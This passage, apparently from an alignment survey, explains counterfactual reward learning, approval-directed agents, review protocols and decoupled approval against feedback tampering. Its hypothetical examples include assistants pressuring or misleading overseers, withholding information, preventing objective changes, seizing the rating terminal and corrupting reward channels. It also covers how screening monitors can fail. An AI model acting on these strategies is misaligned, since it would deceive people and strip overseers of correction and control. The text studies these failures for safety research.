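Counterfactual learning doesn't require a model of what people's feedback reveals about a hidden goal. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If an agent must follow the instructions someone placed in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change them. If it must follow whatever the envelope contains in an hour, it can write its own instructions. But if it must follow the instructions the envelope *would have contained* had nobody turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because they would be no evidence of what somebody else would have written.

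In this method, designers first choose a fixed *safe policy* that should have little influence on people. The agent learns how people's feedback changes the reward function, and uses this to predict the reward function that following the safe policy would have produced. It then chooses its real actions to maximize that function. In the world of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would have corrected its reward function to favour diamonds, so it can collect diamonds without making the visit.

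Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world based on the career example. The father is one step from the start, the mother is two steps in the other direction, and the agent loses 0.1 points per step. The safe policy is to go to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The table shows each agent's average score under the best behaviour it learned. In the first two rows, the agents have the parents' answers in advance.

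| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own measure | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because banking counts fully only after it hears that answer. In the second, it avoids both parents and heads for the money, since its reward function stays half "banker" as long as it doesn't ask. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. The counterfactual agent's higher score in that case depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. The unnecessary trip in the first case is stronger evidence against the ordinary agent, because the trip lowers its score under both reward functions.

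### What the guarantee allows

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues prove that the only instrumental goal a direct learner can have for people's feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. The only such goal a counterfactual learner can have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the reward function that the safe policy would have produced. In the diagrams for both learners, every path from the feedback to a reward passes through the agent's later actions, so the feedback matters only as a guide to those actions.

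Like current-reward-function optimization, the counterfactual version of the guarantee assumes that the reward function is private, state-based and uninformative about how the world works. Direct learning needs the corresponding assumptions about people's feedback. The agent must also judge its plans by its current learning process, or it could gain by replacing that process with a more convenient one.

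An agent that wants better information may get it in ways people would hate. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about their preferences. Even an assistant that completely shares its user's goal can have a reason to give them false information. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a user has to choose between two computers that both specialize in ordinary processing. The assistant makes one of them look like a machine with powerful graphics processors, so the user's choice reveals which type they prefer. The assistant uses this when it later schedules a job for them.

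This incentive disappears if the user can tell the assistant what they prefer. But answering questions takes time, so a trick may be more convenient for an assistant with many decisions to make. Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" rather than deception because a user who knew the assistant's strategy could still form accurate beliefs, though few users will know it that well.

**Wrong models of people.** A direct learner never observes the intended goal, so it can't check how reliably feedback reflects that goal. Its designers have to supply this part of the model. They often assume *Boltzmann rationality*, in which people usually choose the better option and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This doesn't describe someone whose answers the agent has already corrupted. If the assistant in the earlier example treated a pressured "yes" like a neutral one, it would become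 90% confident when it should have stayed at 50%. It would have no reason to apply pressure, but would learn the wrong lesson if it did. If its designers instead assumed that people are most honest under pressure, it would have a reason to apply pressure.

Even a correct model of human error can give the assistant a reason to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues describe a user who must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better setting, while the full manual also gives its exact value. A Boltzmann-rational user with a typical error rate in this model averages about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because the user makes more mistakes when they know little is at stake. The assistant therefore shows only the summary. The gain is small, and an assistant that overestimated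 people's error rate could easily withhold too much.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) addresses the mismatch by influencing people to express their preferences in ways that better fit the model, rather than changing the model. This may make their feedback easier to interpret, but it also means the designers are shaping the evidence the system learns from.

A direct learner may also dismiss a correction as uninformative. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that its manager wants a project to continue, and the manager presses "stop". The assistant believes that a manager who wants to stop presses the button 90% of the time, and that one who wants to continue presses it by mistake 30% of the time. It is still 97% sure that the manager wants to continue, so it carries on. If it believed the mistake happened only 1% of the time, its confidence would fall to 52%.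 A wrong assumption about the manager's reliability could therefore make the button nearly useless.

A counterfactual learner may ignore a correction for another reason. Suppose the agent damages something, and its user then adds a rule against such damage. If the agent had followed the safe policy, the damage would not have happened, and the user might not have added the rule. The agent may therefore disregard the rule in the situation that prompted it.

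Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest a fallback that applies the TI-ignoring design to the learning process, so that the agent doesn't resist changes to it. If the learning goes wrong, people can switch it off and leave the agent with a fixed reward function that they can edit. Armstrong and colleagues warn that any learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The fallback doesn't avoid this, but an agent that ignores possible modifications doesn't plan to exploit them. The fallback seems safer than direct learning alone for an overseer who doubts their model of their own behaviour.

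### When the overseer really does change

These methods look for a reward function that the agent can't influence. But what people want can change for good reasons, sometimes because of what the agent tells them. A student may come to enjoy a subject, or someone in therapy may stop wanting things that hurt them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. When she later asks for fast food, the assistant has to decide which request to follow.

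An assistant that serves only a person's original preferences can keep her from changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It continues to encourage those patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. Serving fixed preferences can also lead an assistant to change a person's preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become one and keeps him at it, although he then dislikes the life and rates it at −10 per step. The assistant changes Derek's preferences as a side effect of pursuing his ambition and gains nothing from the change itself.

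If Alice's future preferences count, the assistant may find that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She would then be content with an outcome that might have horrified her earlier self.

Counterfactual preferences fall between these two. Carroll and colleagues consider judging each moment by the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI, much like counterfactual learning with inaction as the safe policy. This allows for people changing their minds without the AI's influence, and the assistant can't improve its score by changing the preferences that count. But it also leaves out any improvement the AI itself might make to a person's values, which may be the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Nor does it help Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the AI, so the assistant would still push him to fulfil it.

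A designer can require all versions of the person to agree instead of choosing one. Carroll and colleagues' *ParetoUD* objective allows a policy only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would find it at least as good as inaction. Among these policies, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This protects Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist, but in his case and many others the only policy it allows is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

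We can't tell from the numbers in such examples which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe either Bob's corruption or an influence that most people would welcome. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that designers need to know why someone's moral judgements have changed. An AI should probably follow the later judgement if the person has thought harder about the question, but it should treat the differences as noise if the answers merely fluctuate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole populations, where values also shift between generations and AI systems can influence many people at once.

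In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply to Carroll and colleagues that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They propose that an AI should try to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change that person. These limits, which they call *meta-preferences*, apply to the whole interaction. One restricts the conflict the AI may create among the person's immediate wants, longer-term goals and values. Another, *reflective endorsement*, restricts how much the person, looking back at the end, may regret the course of events.

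This describes good tutoring and therapy better than a ban on influence does, and it gives designers something more specific to argue about. But reflective endorsement relies on the person's final judgement, which the AI may have shaped. Bob might sincerely endorse everything that made him a conspiracy theorist and feel little conflict between his wants and his values. Protection would then have to come from the other limits Kanwal and Tran propose, on manipulation and on how far the AI may shift a person's preferences or beliefs. Those limits need a standard that doesn't depend on the changed person's approval, and the framework leaves designers to decide how to measure such changes and how much to allow.

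## Approval-directed agents

The learners described so far estimate what an overseer wants and then plan to achieve it. An *approval-directed agent* instead estimates what its overseer would think of each action it could take next, and takes the one they would rate highest. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this in 2014 in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. He calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give every available action if he considered it at length:

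$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{rating Hugh would give } a \text{ on long consideration}\big].$$

Arthur tries to predict the result of a hypothetical rating process in which Hugh takes part. Hugh usually doesn't rate anything in reality, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs while he does something else.

The design avoids some problems with agents that learn a goal, such as the agent that interrogates its user by force. In a worse case that Christiano considers, the agent takes the user's brain apart to learn the user's preferences. An approval-directed agent needs very little insight to predict that the user would rate this badly, however much the agent would learn from it.

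### The weaker of two judges

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the quality of his decisions is limited by whichever of them is less able. In chess, for example, Arthur doesn't play the best move if it is a sacrifice that Hugh would mistake for a blunder even after long thought.

Arthur could do the job better than Hugh himself, because the hypothetical Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur has to make in a second, with the help of powerful computers and a staff of assistants. He can also judge much smaller decisions. Instead of rating a chess program's final move, for example, he could rate each choice about which line of play to examine next. Christiano expects that a system built from billions of such choices could be much smarter than Hugh.

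Hugh's assistants can include Arthur. *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, another of Christiano's Arbital posts, defines an action's rating as what Hugh would say if someone asked him about it *instead of* Arthur taking it. Before answering, Hugh can consult a second copy of Arthur. That copy works by the same rule, so it has its own Hugh, who can consult a third copy. In practice, the system would ask the real Hugh about a random sample of actions and train a model on his answers. As Arthur improved, Hugh would have better help and give better ratings, which would improve Arthur further.

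Assistants can pass along mistakes in the same way. One critic of Christiano's work imagines an assistant that learns early to keep distressing information from its overseer. If that assistant then helps the overseer judge every later assistant, they may all inherit the flaw.

In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano considers the objection that approval-directed decisions can never be better than the overseer's judgement. He replies that inferring people's goals and seeking their approval are complements, so a designer doesn't have to choose between them.

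Hugh also has to rate actions with Arthur's uncertainty in mind. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse if he drives across it, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh should approve of crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, or else make his ratings reflect the stakes. If Hugh would rate crossing 1 if the bridge holds and −100 if it collapses, and would rate waiting 0.9, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and Arthur waits.

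### Mild failure and no locked-in goal

Christiano's main argument for the design is that its mistakes should be mild. If Hugh were apathetic and judged every action superficially, Arthur would do mediocre work. Hugh would soon notice, unless he had approved of actions that hid the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from the people who would correct it.

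Christiano later widened the argument to what he calls *act-based agents*, which follow their users' short-term preferences about what to do. In an Arbital post, he includes in this category approval-directed agents, agents that do what the user would tell them to do, and agents that learn only the user's narrow preferences about their behaviour. He pictures the correct interpretation of those preferences as the centre of a huge crater. Even an agent with a vague understanding of people can predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do and won't manipulate them, and this should eventually lead it to the centre.

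The post also reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, that a model of human approval might learn the general rule that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, get the utility function slightly wrong, and then kill its users because doing so maximizes that function. Christiano answers that this is an absurd prediction about what people would approve of, and that a competent predictor should at least detect its own uncertainty. A comment by Ryan Carey seems harder to answer. The crater may well be wide among the actions people usually take, but an agent that searches for the highest-rated action will also consider very unusual ones, where its predictions may be much worse.

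A second claimed advantage is that designers don't have to commit to a goal. When something unforeseen happens, Arthur does what Hugh would approve of in that situation. He can change his own reasoning or his overseer if Hugh would approve of the change. Unlike a TI-considering agent, Arthur protects his way of making decisions only if Hugh would rate that highly. This flexibility also means that anyone who persuades Hugh to hand over the overseer's role gains control of Arthur.

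Finally, judging actions requires much less wisdom than judging futures. To say whether a future would be good, people might first have to settle what kind of society they want. To judge an action, Hugh needs to know only what the agent knows. Christiano gives the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the AI's evidence, not which one actually does.

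All these advantages depend on what "the rating Hugh would give" means. Christiano describes several definitions, which give Arthur different incentives.

### A hypothetical verdict

In the simplest version, Arthur has a program that can estimate the answer to any question in ordinary language. For each available action, he asks it how Hugh would rate the action from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

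Nothing Arthur does can change this rating, because it is the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action and Arthur hadn't taken it. If the action would hypnotize Hugh, the hypothetical Hugh judges it without being hypnotized. The causal influence diagram therefore has no path from Arthur's action through the real Hugh's state of mind to the rating, so Arthur has no instrumental goal to manipulate him.

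But the hypothetical Hugh still has to be told what the action is, and the description could affect him. Commenters on Christiano's essay discussed a computer that shows a simulated Hugh every possible sequence of actions and carries out the one he rates highest. The search could find a sequence whose description brainwashes him into approving. One reply was that this would be less likely if Arthur compared single actions, since a short action leaves less room for an elaborate trick. The sequence might also be harmless when carried out, because the brainwashing comes from reading the description. Even so, Arthur would be choosing actions for their effect on an imaginary reader rather than for their merits, so his method would select misleading actions even though he wasn't trying to influence anyone.

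Christiano also notes that thinking for a very long time might change what Hugh cares about, or convince him that he is living in a simulation. This is one reason to ask what he would say after only a few hours, preferably at his desk under normal conditions. Another problem Christiano raises is that designers could specify the wrong overseer by accident. If that overseer were intelligent and had aims of its own, it would approve of actions that looked reasonable to the real Hugh, so that he would not notice the error and fix it. Arthur would then deceive Hugh because this overseer approved of it. Christiano thinks a failed attempt to describe Hugh is unlikely to describe another being of similar intelligence, and would probably be harmless.

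The real Hugh might also approve of manipulation, including manipulation of himself. Someone who knows they panic easily could want an assistant to keep bad news from them, and an approval-directed agent would do so.

### A prediction of what Hugh will enter

If no program can answer such questions, Arthur has to learn what Hugh approves of from examples. In this version, Hugh can enter a rating for any action Arthur took or could have taken in the past. At each step, Arthur predicts the rating Hugh will enter for each available action and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. These predictions are about a real person in the future, and Arthur's action may affect that person.

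Christiano nevertheless wrote that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate the ratings. A commenter disagreed and thought Arthur looked much like an ordinary reward-maximizer whose objective covers only its next reward. The commenter expected Arthur to use any argument he found that would turn Hugh into an uncritical admirer.

Christiano replied that an action can affect its own rating in two ways, by changing *which action* is rated and by changing *who* rates it. A reward-maximizer takes both into account. When Arthur compares actions, he considers only the first. He uses the same estimate of how likely it is that someone will have manipulated the rater for every action.

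This matters for the assistant that can send an honest or a pressuring report. As before, the overseer would rate the honest report 7 and the pressuring report 1, but would rate the pressuring report 10 after being pressured. Suppose a pressured overseer would also rate the honest report 4.

| Report | Rating from an unpressured overseer | Rating from a pressured overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 4 |
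| Pressuring | 1 | 10 |

A reward-maximizer compares the 7 with the 10 and applies pressure. Let $p$ be the approval-directed assistant's estimate of the probability that its overseer will have been pressured. It scores the two reports as follows:

$$\text{honest: } 7(1-p) + 4p = 7 - 3p \qquad\qquad \text{pressuring: } (1-p) + 10p = 1 + 9p$$

Pressure scores higher only if $p$ is above 0.5, but $p$ is mostly a prediction of what the assistant will do. If it expects to be honest, honesty scores 7 against 1. If it expects to apply pressure, pressure scores 10 against 4. Either expectation therefore comes true. Christiano accepted that both outcomes are possible and that which one occurs would have to depend on details of how the agent is built. Such an agent is safer than one that manipulates whenever it benefits from doing so, but this is a much weaker property than making no effort to manipulate.

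An approval-directed agent gains nothing from manipulation that would raise all ratings equally. In Christiano's example, action X makes the overseer, Hugh, raise every rating by 0.2, but he always rates another action, Y, 0.1 above X. Suppose he would normally rate X 0.5 and Y 0.6. A reward-maximizer prefers X because taking it earns 0.7, while taking Y earns 0.6. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, prefers Y because its rating is 0.1 higher whether or not Hugh has been influenced.

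These results require ratings for actions that Arthur *didn't* take. If Hugh rated only the actions Arthur took, the records would contain honest reports rated 7 by unpressured people and pressuring reports rated 10 by pressured people. A model trained on these records would predict 7 and 10, the same numbers that lead the reward-maximizer to apply pressure.

Choosing one action at a time doesn't limit how long a plan can take. The commenter described an action that disables the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings and starts a slow attack on it. Months later, the attacker enters the top rating for that first action. Christiano agreed that Arthur's expectation of such a takeover could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He was more worried about outsiders. If Arthur expects someone else to seize the terminal, Arthur may start acting on the ratings that person will enter, which may allow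 them to seize it.

Christiano suggested making each action too small to contain a plan for taking control, and asking how Hugh, the overseer, would have rated the action if it hadn't happened. The second suggestion brings back the hypothetical verdict, at least as what the training data for Arthur, the agent, should reflect. Christiano considered learning from examples promising but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

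### Human review of a few proposals

Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a later proposal that is close to something programmers could write today. It uses two learning programs. Program A proposes actions, and program B can challenge them.

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases, the system simply carries it out.
2. In the remaining 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it doesn't, B scores 0 and the system carries out the action.
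3. If B does challenge it, a human operator examines the proposal with help from further approval-directed agents, whose own actions are always open to challenge.
4. The operator gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and gives B +1 or −1 for the challenge.
5. The system discards the proposal and asks A for another.

If B thinks the operator will uphold its challenge with probability $q$, challenging is worth $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ on average, so B should challenge whenever it thinks it is more likely than not to be right. Reviewing so few actions doesn't in itself encourage A to misbehave in the rest, because A can't tell in advance which proposals will be reviewed and learns to propose actions that would score well if reviewed. But it does delay correction. If A develops a bad habit, the system will act on it about 99 times on average before B can object.

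The system never carries out an action that the operator has scored, so the action's effects on the world can't influence its score. But the proposal can still influence the score through the operator's state of mind, because a real person reads it before giving a verdict. A could therefore gain by writing a misleading justification, for example. The protocol relies on B and the operator's assistants to make such attempts fail.

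Christiano says this requires AI systems to be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. It also requires that the operator, with help, be able to evaluate those explanations as well as the assistants could. Finally, A must not be able to learn to produce proposals that are bad but immune to criticism, such as one that impairs the operator's judgement as soon as they look at it.

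Christiano divides possible manipulation into *recoverable* and *unrecoverable* attacks. If A tries to deceive the operator, the attack may be recoverable because B can point out the deception. If A threatens the operator or takes over their computer so that it registers approval before B can respond, the attack is unrecoverable. Practice runs can reveal the weaknesses behind minor attacks, but they are little help against an attack that would be catastrophic the first time. He says it is unclear how well the protocol would resist manipulation by systems much more intelligent than their users.

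An earlier draft included another safeguard, a slightly less intelligent program that screened everything A and B wrote before the operator saw it. Christiano removed it after realizing that A and B might in effect communicate with the program, so nobody could rely on its limitations. He thought this might be a sign of further surprises. As an alternative, he mentions training the system to imitate people instead of seeking their approval, although imitation works badly for tasks that people can't do or do very differently.

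### Approving the agent's thoughts

All three versions leave open how Arthur finds his highest-rated action. He might do it by pursuing goals internally. For instance, he might run a calculation to predict Hugh better, or search for a security flaw because exploiting it would get a high rating.

Christiano proposes making the internal steps approval-directed too. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Hugh might wrongly approve of a harmful action that he doesn't understand, and an agent searching for the highest rating could find that action. But he would disapprove of a *search* for actions that fool him, so an internally approval-directed agent wouldn't begin one. In the assistant's case, Hugh would only need to recognize that "look for the wording that will make the overseer afraid to disagree" is a bad way to write a report, which is much easier than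 recognizing every intimidating report.

An approval-directed agent can't check every operation against Hugh's approval. Working out whether he would approve of anything takes many operations, so at some level the computer must follow its program without asking. Christiano points out that goal-directed systems have the same limit. A chess program moves numbers around in its memory by following instructions, without evaluating whether each operation helps it win. Somebody wrote those instructions, or training produced them, because they help the program win overall.

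One critic argued that whether a small step is acceptable often depends on distant consequences, so judging it well requires something like a complete human conscience. Consulting that conscience about every step would make the system too slow to compete, and a faster approximation would miss subtle considerations. The overseer would also have to judge technical changes to the agent's reasoning, and people may be overconfident about these. Another commenter suspected that the idea only moves Hugh's errors from actions to thoughts, since he can misjudge both.

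Standard training methods may also work against approval-direction. They adjust a network's internal workings based on how its final output is rated, so they can reward whatever thinking led to a high rating, including thinking Hugh would dislike. In 2014, Christiano doubted that this kind of black-box search could produce approval-directed agents at all, but he later thought it probably could. *Concrete approval-directed agents* still leaves open how to let feedback shape a system's internal processes, and how the properties of a system made of approval-directed parts would follow from those of the parts.

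### The human as evaluator

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* treats approval-directed agents as a counterpart to observation-utility agents, a class that Demski says includes assistance games. Approval-directed agents use a human as the evaluator instead of a utility function. In Demski's view, this avoids the hard problem of wireheading much as using the current utility function avoids the easy problem.

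Designers then face the new problems of knowing whether they can trust the learned model of human judgement and of making an agent that chooses one approved action at a time perform as well as agents that plan ahead. Demski's reading best fits Christiano's hypothetical verdict, in which a representation of Hugh evaluates actions before Arthur takes any of them. The review protocol relies on an overseer in the world, although it limits what the agent can do to that overseer.

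Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, revived the idea in March 2026 in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's training scheme in which a person and their AI assistants together train a more capable assistant, then repeat the process. Byrnes doesn't believe that IDA would produce very powerful systems but thinks approval-direction may be worth keeping without it.

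He restates it as the contrast between maximizing a human's later evaluation and having the *current* human evaluate the agent's plans. A person can't do this directly, because a capable agent might consider billions or trillions of plans, all expressed in its own model of the world. So the evaluator must be a learned substitute, which may make mistakes or fail to understand the plan.

Byrnes argues that people already have something like this evaluator. In his example, Alex takes pride in being honest because he greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to receive Hugh's praise. He could trick Hugh into thinking he is honest, and may be certain that it would work. But when he considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so it feels wrong to him now even though the trick would please the real Hugh later.

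Byrnes hypothesises that this comes from an innate drive, which he calls *Approval Reward*, that makes it pleasant to think of oneself as someone an admired person would approve of. The everyday behaviour is much less controversial than this hypothesis, and it suggests that a generally intelligent mind can care about someone's approval without being willing to get it by deception.

It is weaker evidence that designers could build such a mind, or that the mind would keep its scruples under strong temptation. Byrnes notes that other considerations might outweigh Alex's pride, and that this pride depends on what Alex *believes* Hugh values. He doesn't offer a method for giving an AI the same motivation.

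Commenters raised several objections:

- **No correction.** If imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, nothing obviously brings it back. Byrnes's critic added that people working in philosophy or long-term strategy mostly seem to want approval from living people, not imagined figures.
- **Human limits.** People who behave well may do so partly because their intelligence and power are limited. An AI developer could copy the motivation and remove those limits.
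- **Fear of discovery.** Honesty towards an admired person may be a strategy for long-term cooperation, since Hugh would turn against Alex if he found out about the trick.
- **The wrong admired figure.** People often seek the approval of a group they identify with. Many copies of an AI might come to care about one another's approval instead of people's, and their values might drift together.

Byrnes replied that he wasn't claiming most people are motivated this way. If even a few sometimes are, then brains can work this way, and he can try to find out how. He also pointed to people who act on their self-image when they are sure nobody will ever know, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. Such cases count against explaining all of this behaviour by fear of discovery. They don't resolve the objection about correction, and in one respect they strengthen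 it, because a person who ignores everyone's actual disapproval will also ignore it when it is justified.

### Whether this is still goal pursuit

A more basic objection is that approval-direction changes very little. Arthur still calculates a score for every option and picks the highest, so he seems to have the goal of maximizing approval, with all the usual reasons to cheat. Oesterheld (2019) also defines an approval-directed agent as one whose goal is to maximize the score an overseer gives it. Issa Rice's notes, *Possibility of act-based agents*, separate this worry from the concern that predicting Hugh well might require goal-seeking processes inside Arthur that could eventually overpower the approval-directed layer.

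Whether an agent gains from changing what happens later is a more useful test than whether it picks the highest score, because almost any consistent choice can be described as maximizing something. Suppose an overseer intends to replace an assistant's objective tonight. Measured by its current objective, the assistant expects 7 points a day for the next 100 days without the change and 2 points a day with it. If it plans for total score and foresees this effect, it expects to gain 500 points by preventing the change. An approval-directed assistant compares only how the overseer would rate its possible next actions, so the 500 points don't affect its choice. If the overseer would give 7 for allowing the change and 1 for obstructing it, the assistant allows it.

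The overseer's ratings can still lead the agent to pursue long-term goals. Christiano advises Hugh to rate actions higher if he expects them to have better consequences, so an agent that follows his ratings will advance his goals as far as he can foresee. Oesterheld makes a related point about decision theories, the rules for choosing under uncertainty. If the overseer scores actions by their expected utility, the agent uses one decision theory to maximize its score, and the overseer uses another to calculate what each action is worth. Which of them describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation. The agent therefore does pursue goals, but in the hypothetical version this pursuit is limited by what Hugh wants and understands, and it gives Arthur no separate interest in keeping Hugh's later opinion high.

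The objection is stronger when it concerns search. Suppose the approval model wrongly gives a 10 to one harmful action in a million, and the best honest action gets a 7. An agent that considers 20 actions will almost never come across one of these harmful actions, but an agent that considers 10 million will almost certainly find at least one and choose it. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to fool the model, because it picks the action with the highest score.

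Turner argues that training an agent to care about an evaluator's output teaches it to look for ways to exploit the evaluator, whereas an agent that cares about diamonds has no interest in plans that only *look* as if they produce diamonds. A critic answered that the second agent also has to predict which plans would produce diamonds, so it too can choose a bad plan because it predicted wrongly. This seems right about errors that an agent finds by accident, but training on approval could still make an agent better at finding them.

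Comparing single actions gives some protection here. A series of actions can lead to disaster only if Hugh would approve of every step, and manipulating him usually includes at least one step he would recognize as wrong. The amount of protection depends on what counts as one action. Christiano sometimes writes as though an action could be a tiny step of reasoning and sometimes as though it could be as broad as helping a user stay in control. In his post on act-based agents, he admits he isn't sure what separates them from ordinary goal-directed ones. A chess player can have preferences about how to think, which move to make, whether to win and what winning would do for their life, and Christiano doesn't know where along this scale the safety benefits disappear. If Hugh approves a month-long project as a single action, Arthur will have to pursue a goal for a month to carry it out.

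## Decoupled approval: rating one action while taking another

An overseer in the world can remain open to influence as long as the agent gains nothing by influencing them. In Christiano's review protocol, the system discards every proposal that the operator scores, so a scored action never takes effect. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a similar separation to standard reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from the same policy. It takes one and asks the overseer to rate the other, and training uses the rating only to make the rated action more or less likely. If the action it takes corrupts the overseer, the inflated rating goes to whichever action the other draw produced.

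### Feedback that an agent can corrupt

Kumar and colleagues formalize the setting as a *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*. At each step the agent takes an action $A_t$ and also sends the overseer a query $K_t$. The overseer's true answer is $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$, but the agent observes

$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).$$

The *corruption function* $c$ depends on the next state, which the agent's action influences, so an action can distort the answer that arrives just after it. The process also includes a true reward function for the intended task, but the agent never sees it, and researchers use it only for evaluation. For a personal assistant, the true reward would be the user's satisfaction, judged by the preferences they had before any manipulation. Corruption would be the gap between those preferences and the ones the user reports.

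In decoupled approval, designers can choose which possible action the agent asks the overseer to rate. This action is the query $k$, and $\delta(s,k)$ measures how much the overseer approves of taking it in state $s$, considering its long-term consequences. Because the rating already accounts for those consequences, the agent can seek only the best immediate rating. In ordinary *coupled* training, the query is the action the agent takes.

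No method can cope with every kind of corruption. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. If any corruption is possible, the robot can't conclude that the shower reward is false, because the reward for baking cakes could be the false one and the shower could be what its owners want. For every true reward function there is an opposite one that, with a suitable corruption function, produces exactly the same observations. The robot therefore can't tell which is true, and any behavior that does well under one does badly under the other.

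Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that treats its reward only as evidence about the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible, even if only two states give false rewards, because it may have no way to find out which two. They attribute this to the fact that an ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reward reported there is too high, the agent has no other report to check it against. An agent that can also learn about the state from other states can compare their reports. If at most $q$ states give false reports and the agent can learn about a state from more than $2q$ others, a majority vote gives that state's true reward.

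Uesato and colleagues apply this idea to actions, and they too need an assumption about corruption. They assume that it adds the same amount to every rating the overseer could give at that moment:

$$c(s, k, d) = d + c_s.$$

A button that adds 10 to the next rating would satisfy this assumption if it added 10 no matter which action the overseer was rating.

### Why equal offsets cancel

The policy-gradient version of the method repeats four steps:

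1. In state $s$, draw an action $a$ and a query $k$ independently from the policy $\pi_\theta$.
2. Take action $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
3. Ask the overseer to rate $k$, and observe $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$.
4. Update the policy's parameters $\theta$, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

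The gradient at the end is the direction to change the parameters to make $k$ more likely, and a higher rating means a bigger step in that direction. Setting $k = a$ would turn this back into coupled training.

Apart from the step size, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

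The offset $c_{s'}$ depends on the action taken and the gradient depends on the action rated. Since the agent draws these independently, the average of their product is the product of their averages. The last factor is zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

An equal bonus for every action can't make them all more likely, because their probabilities have to add up to 1. The bonus therefore cancels, and the average update is the same as uncorrupted ratings would have produced. A lasting offset also cancels, as long as it is the same for every action the overseer might rate.

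Decoupled approval works even if the overseer doesn't recognize tampering. However, the proof covers only the average update. A single update can still point the wrong way, so large offsets make training noisier.

### Work against tampering

An example based on one in the paper's appendix has two actions, work and tampering. The overseer's true rating is 1 for work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever the overseer rates next. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent tampers. The average observed ratings are:

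| Action rated | Coupled training | Decoupled training |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | $1 + 10p$ |
| Tampering | 10 | $10p$ |

Coupled training favours tampering by 9 points, while decoupled training favours working by 1 point however often the agent tampers. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of working, its average change per unit of step size is $p(1-p)$ times working's lead over tampering in points, where $p$ is the probability of working. When the agent tampers half the time, the average change is −2.25 under coupled training and +0.25 under decoupled training.

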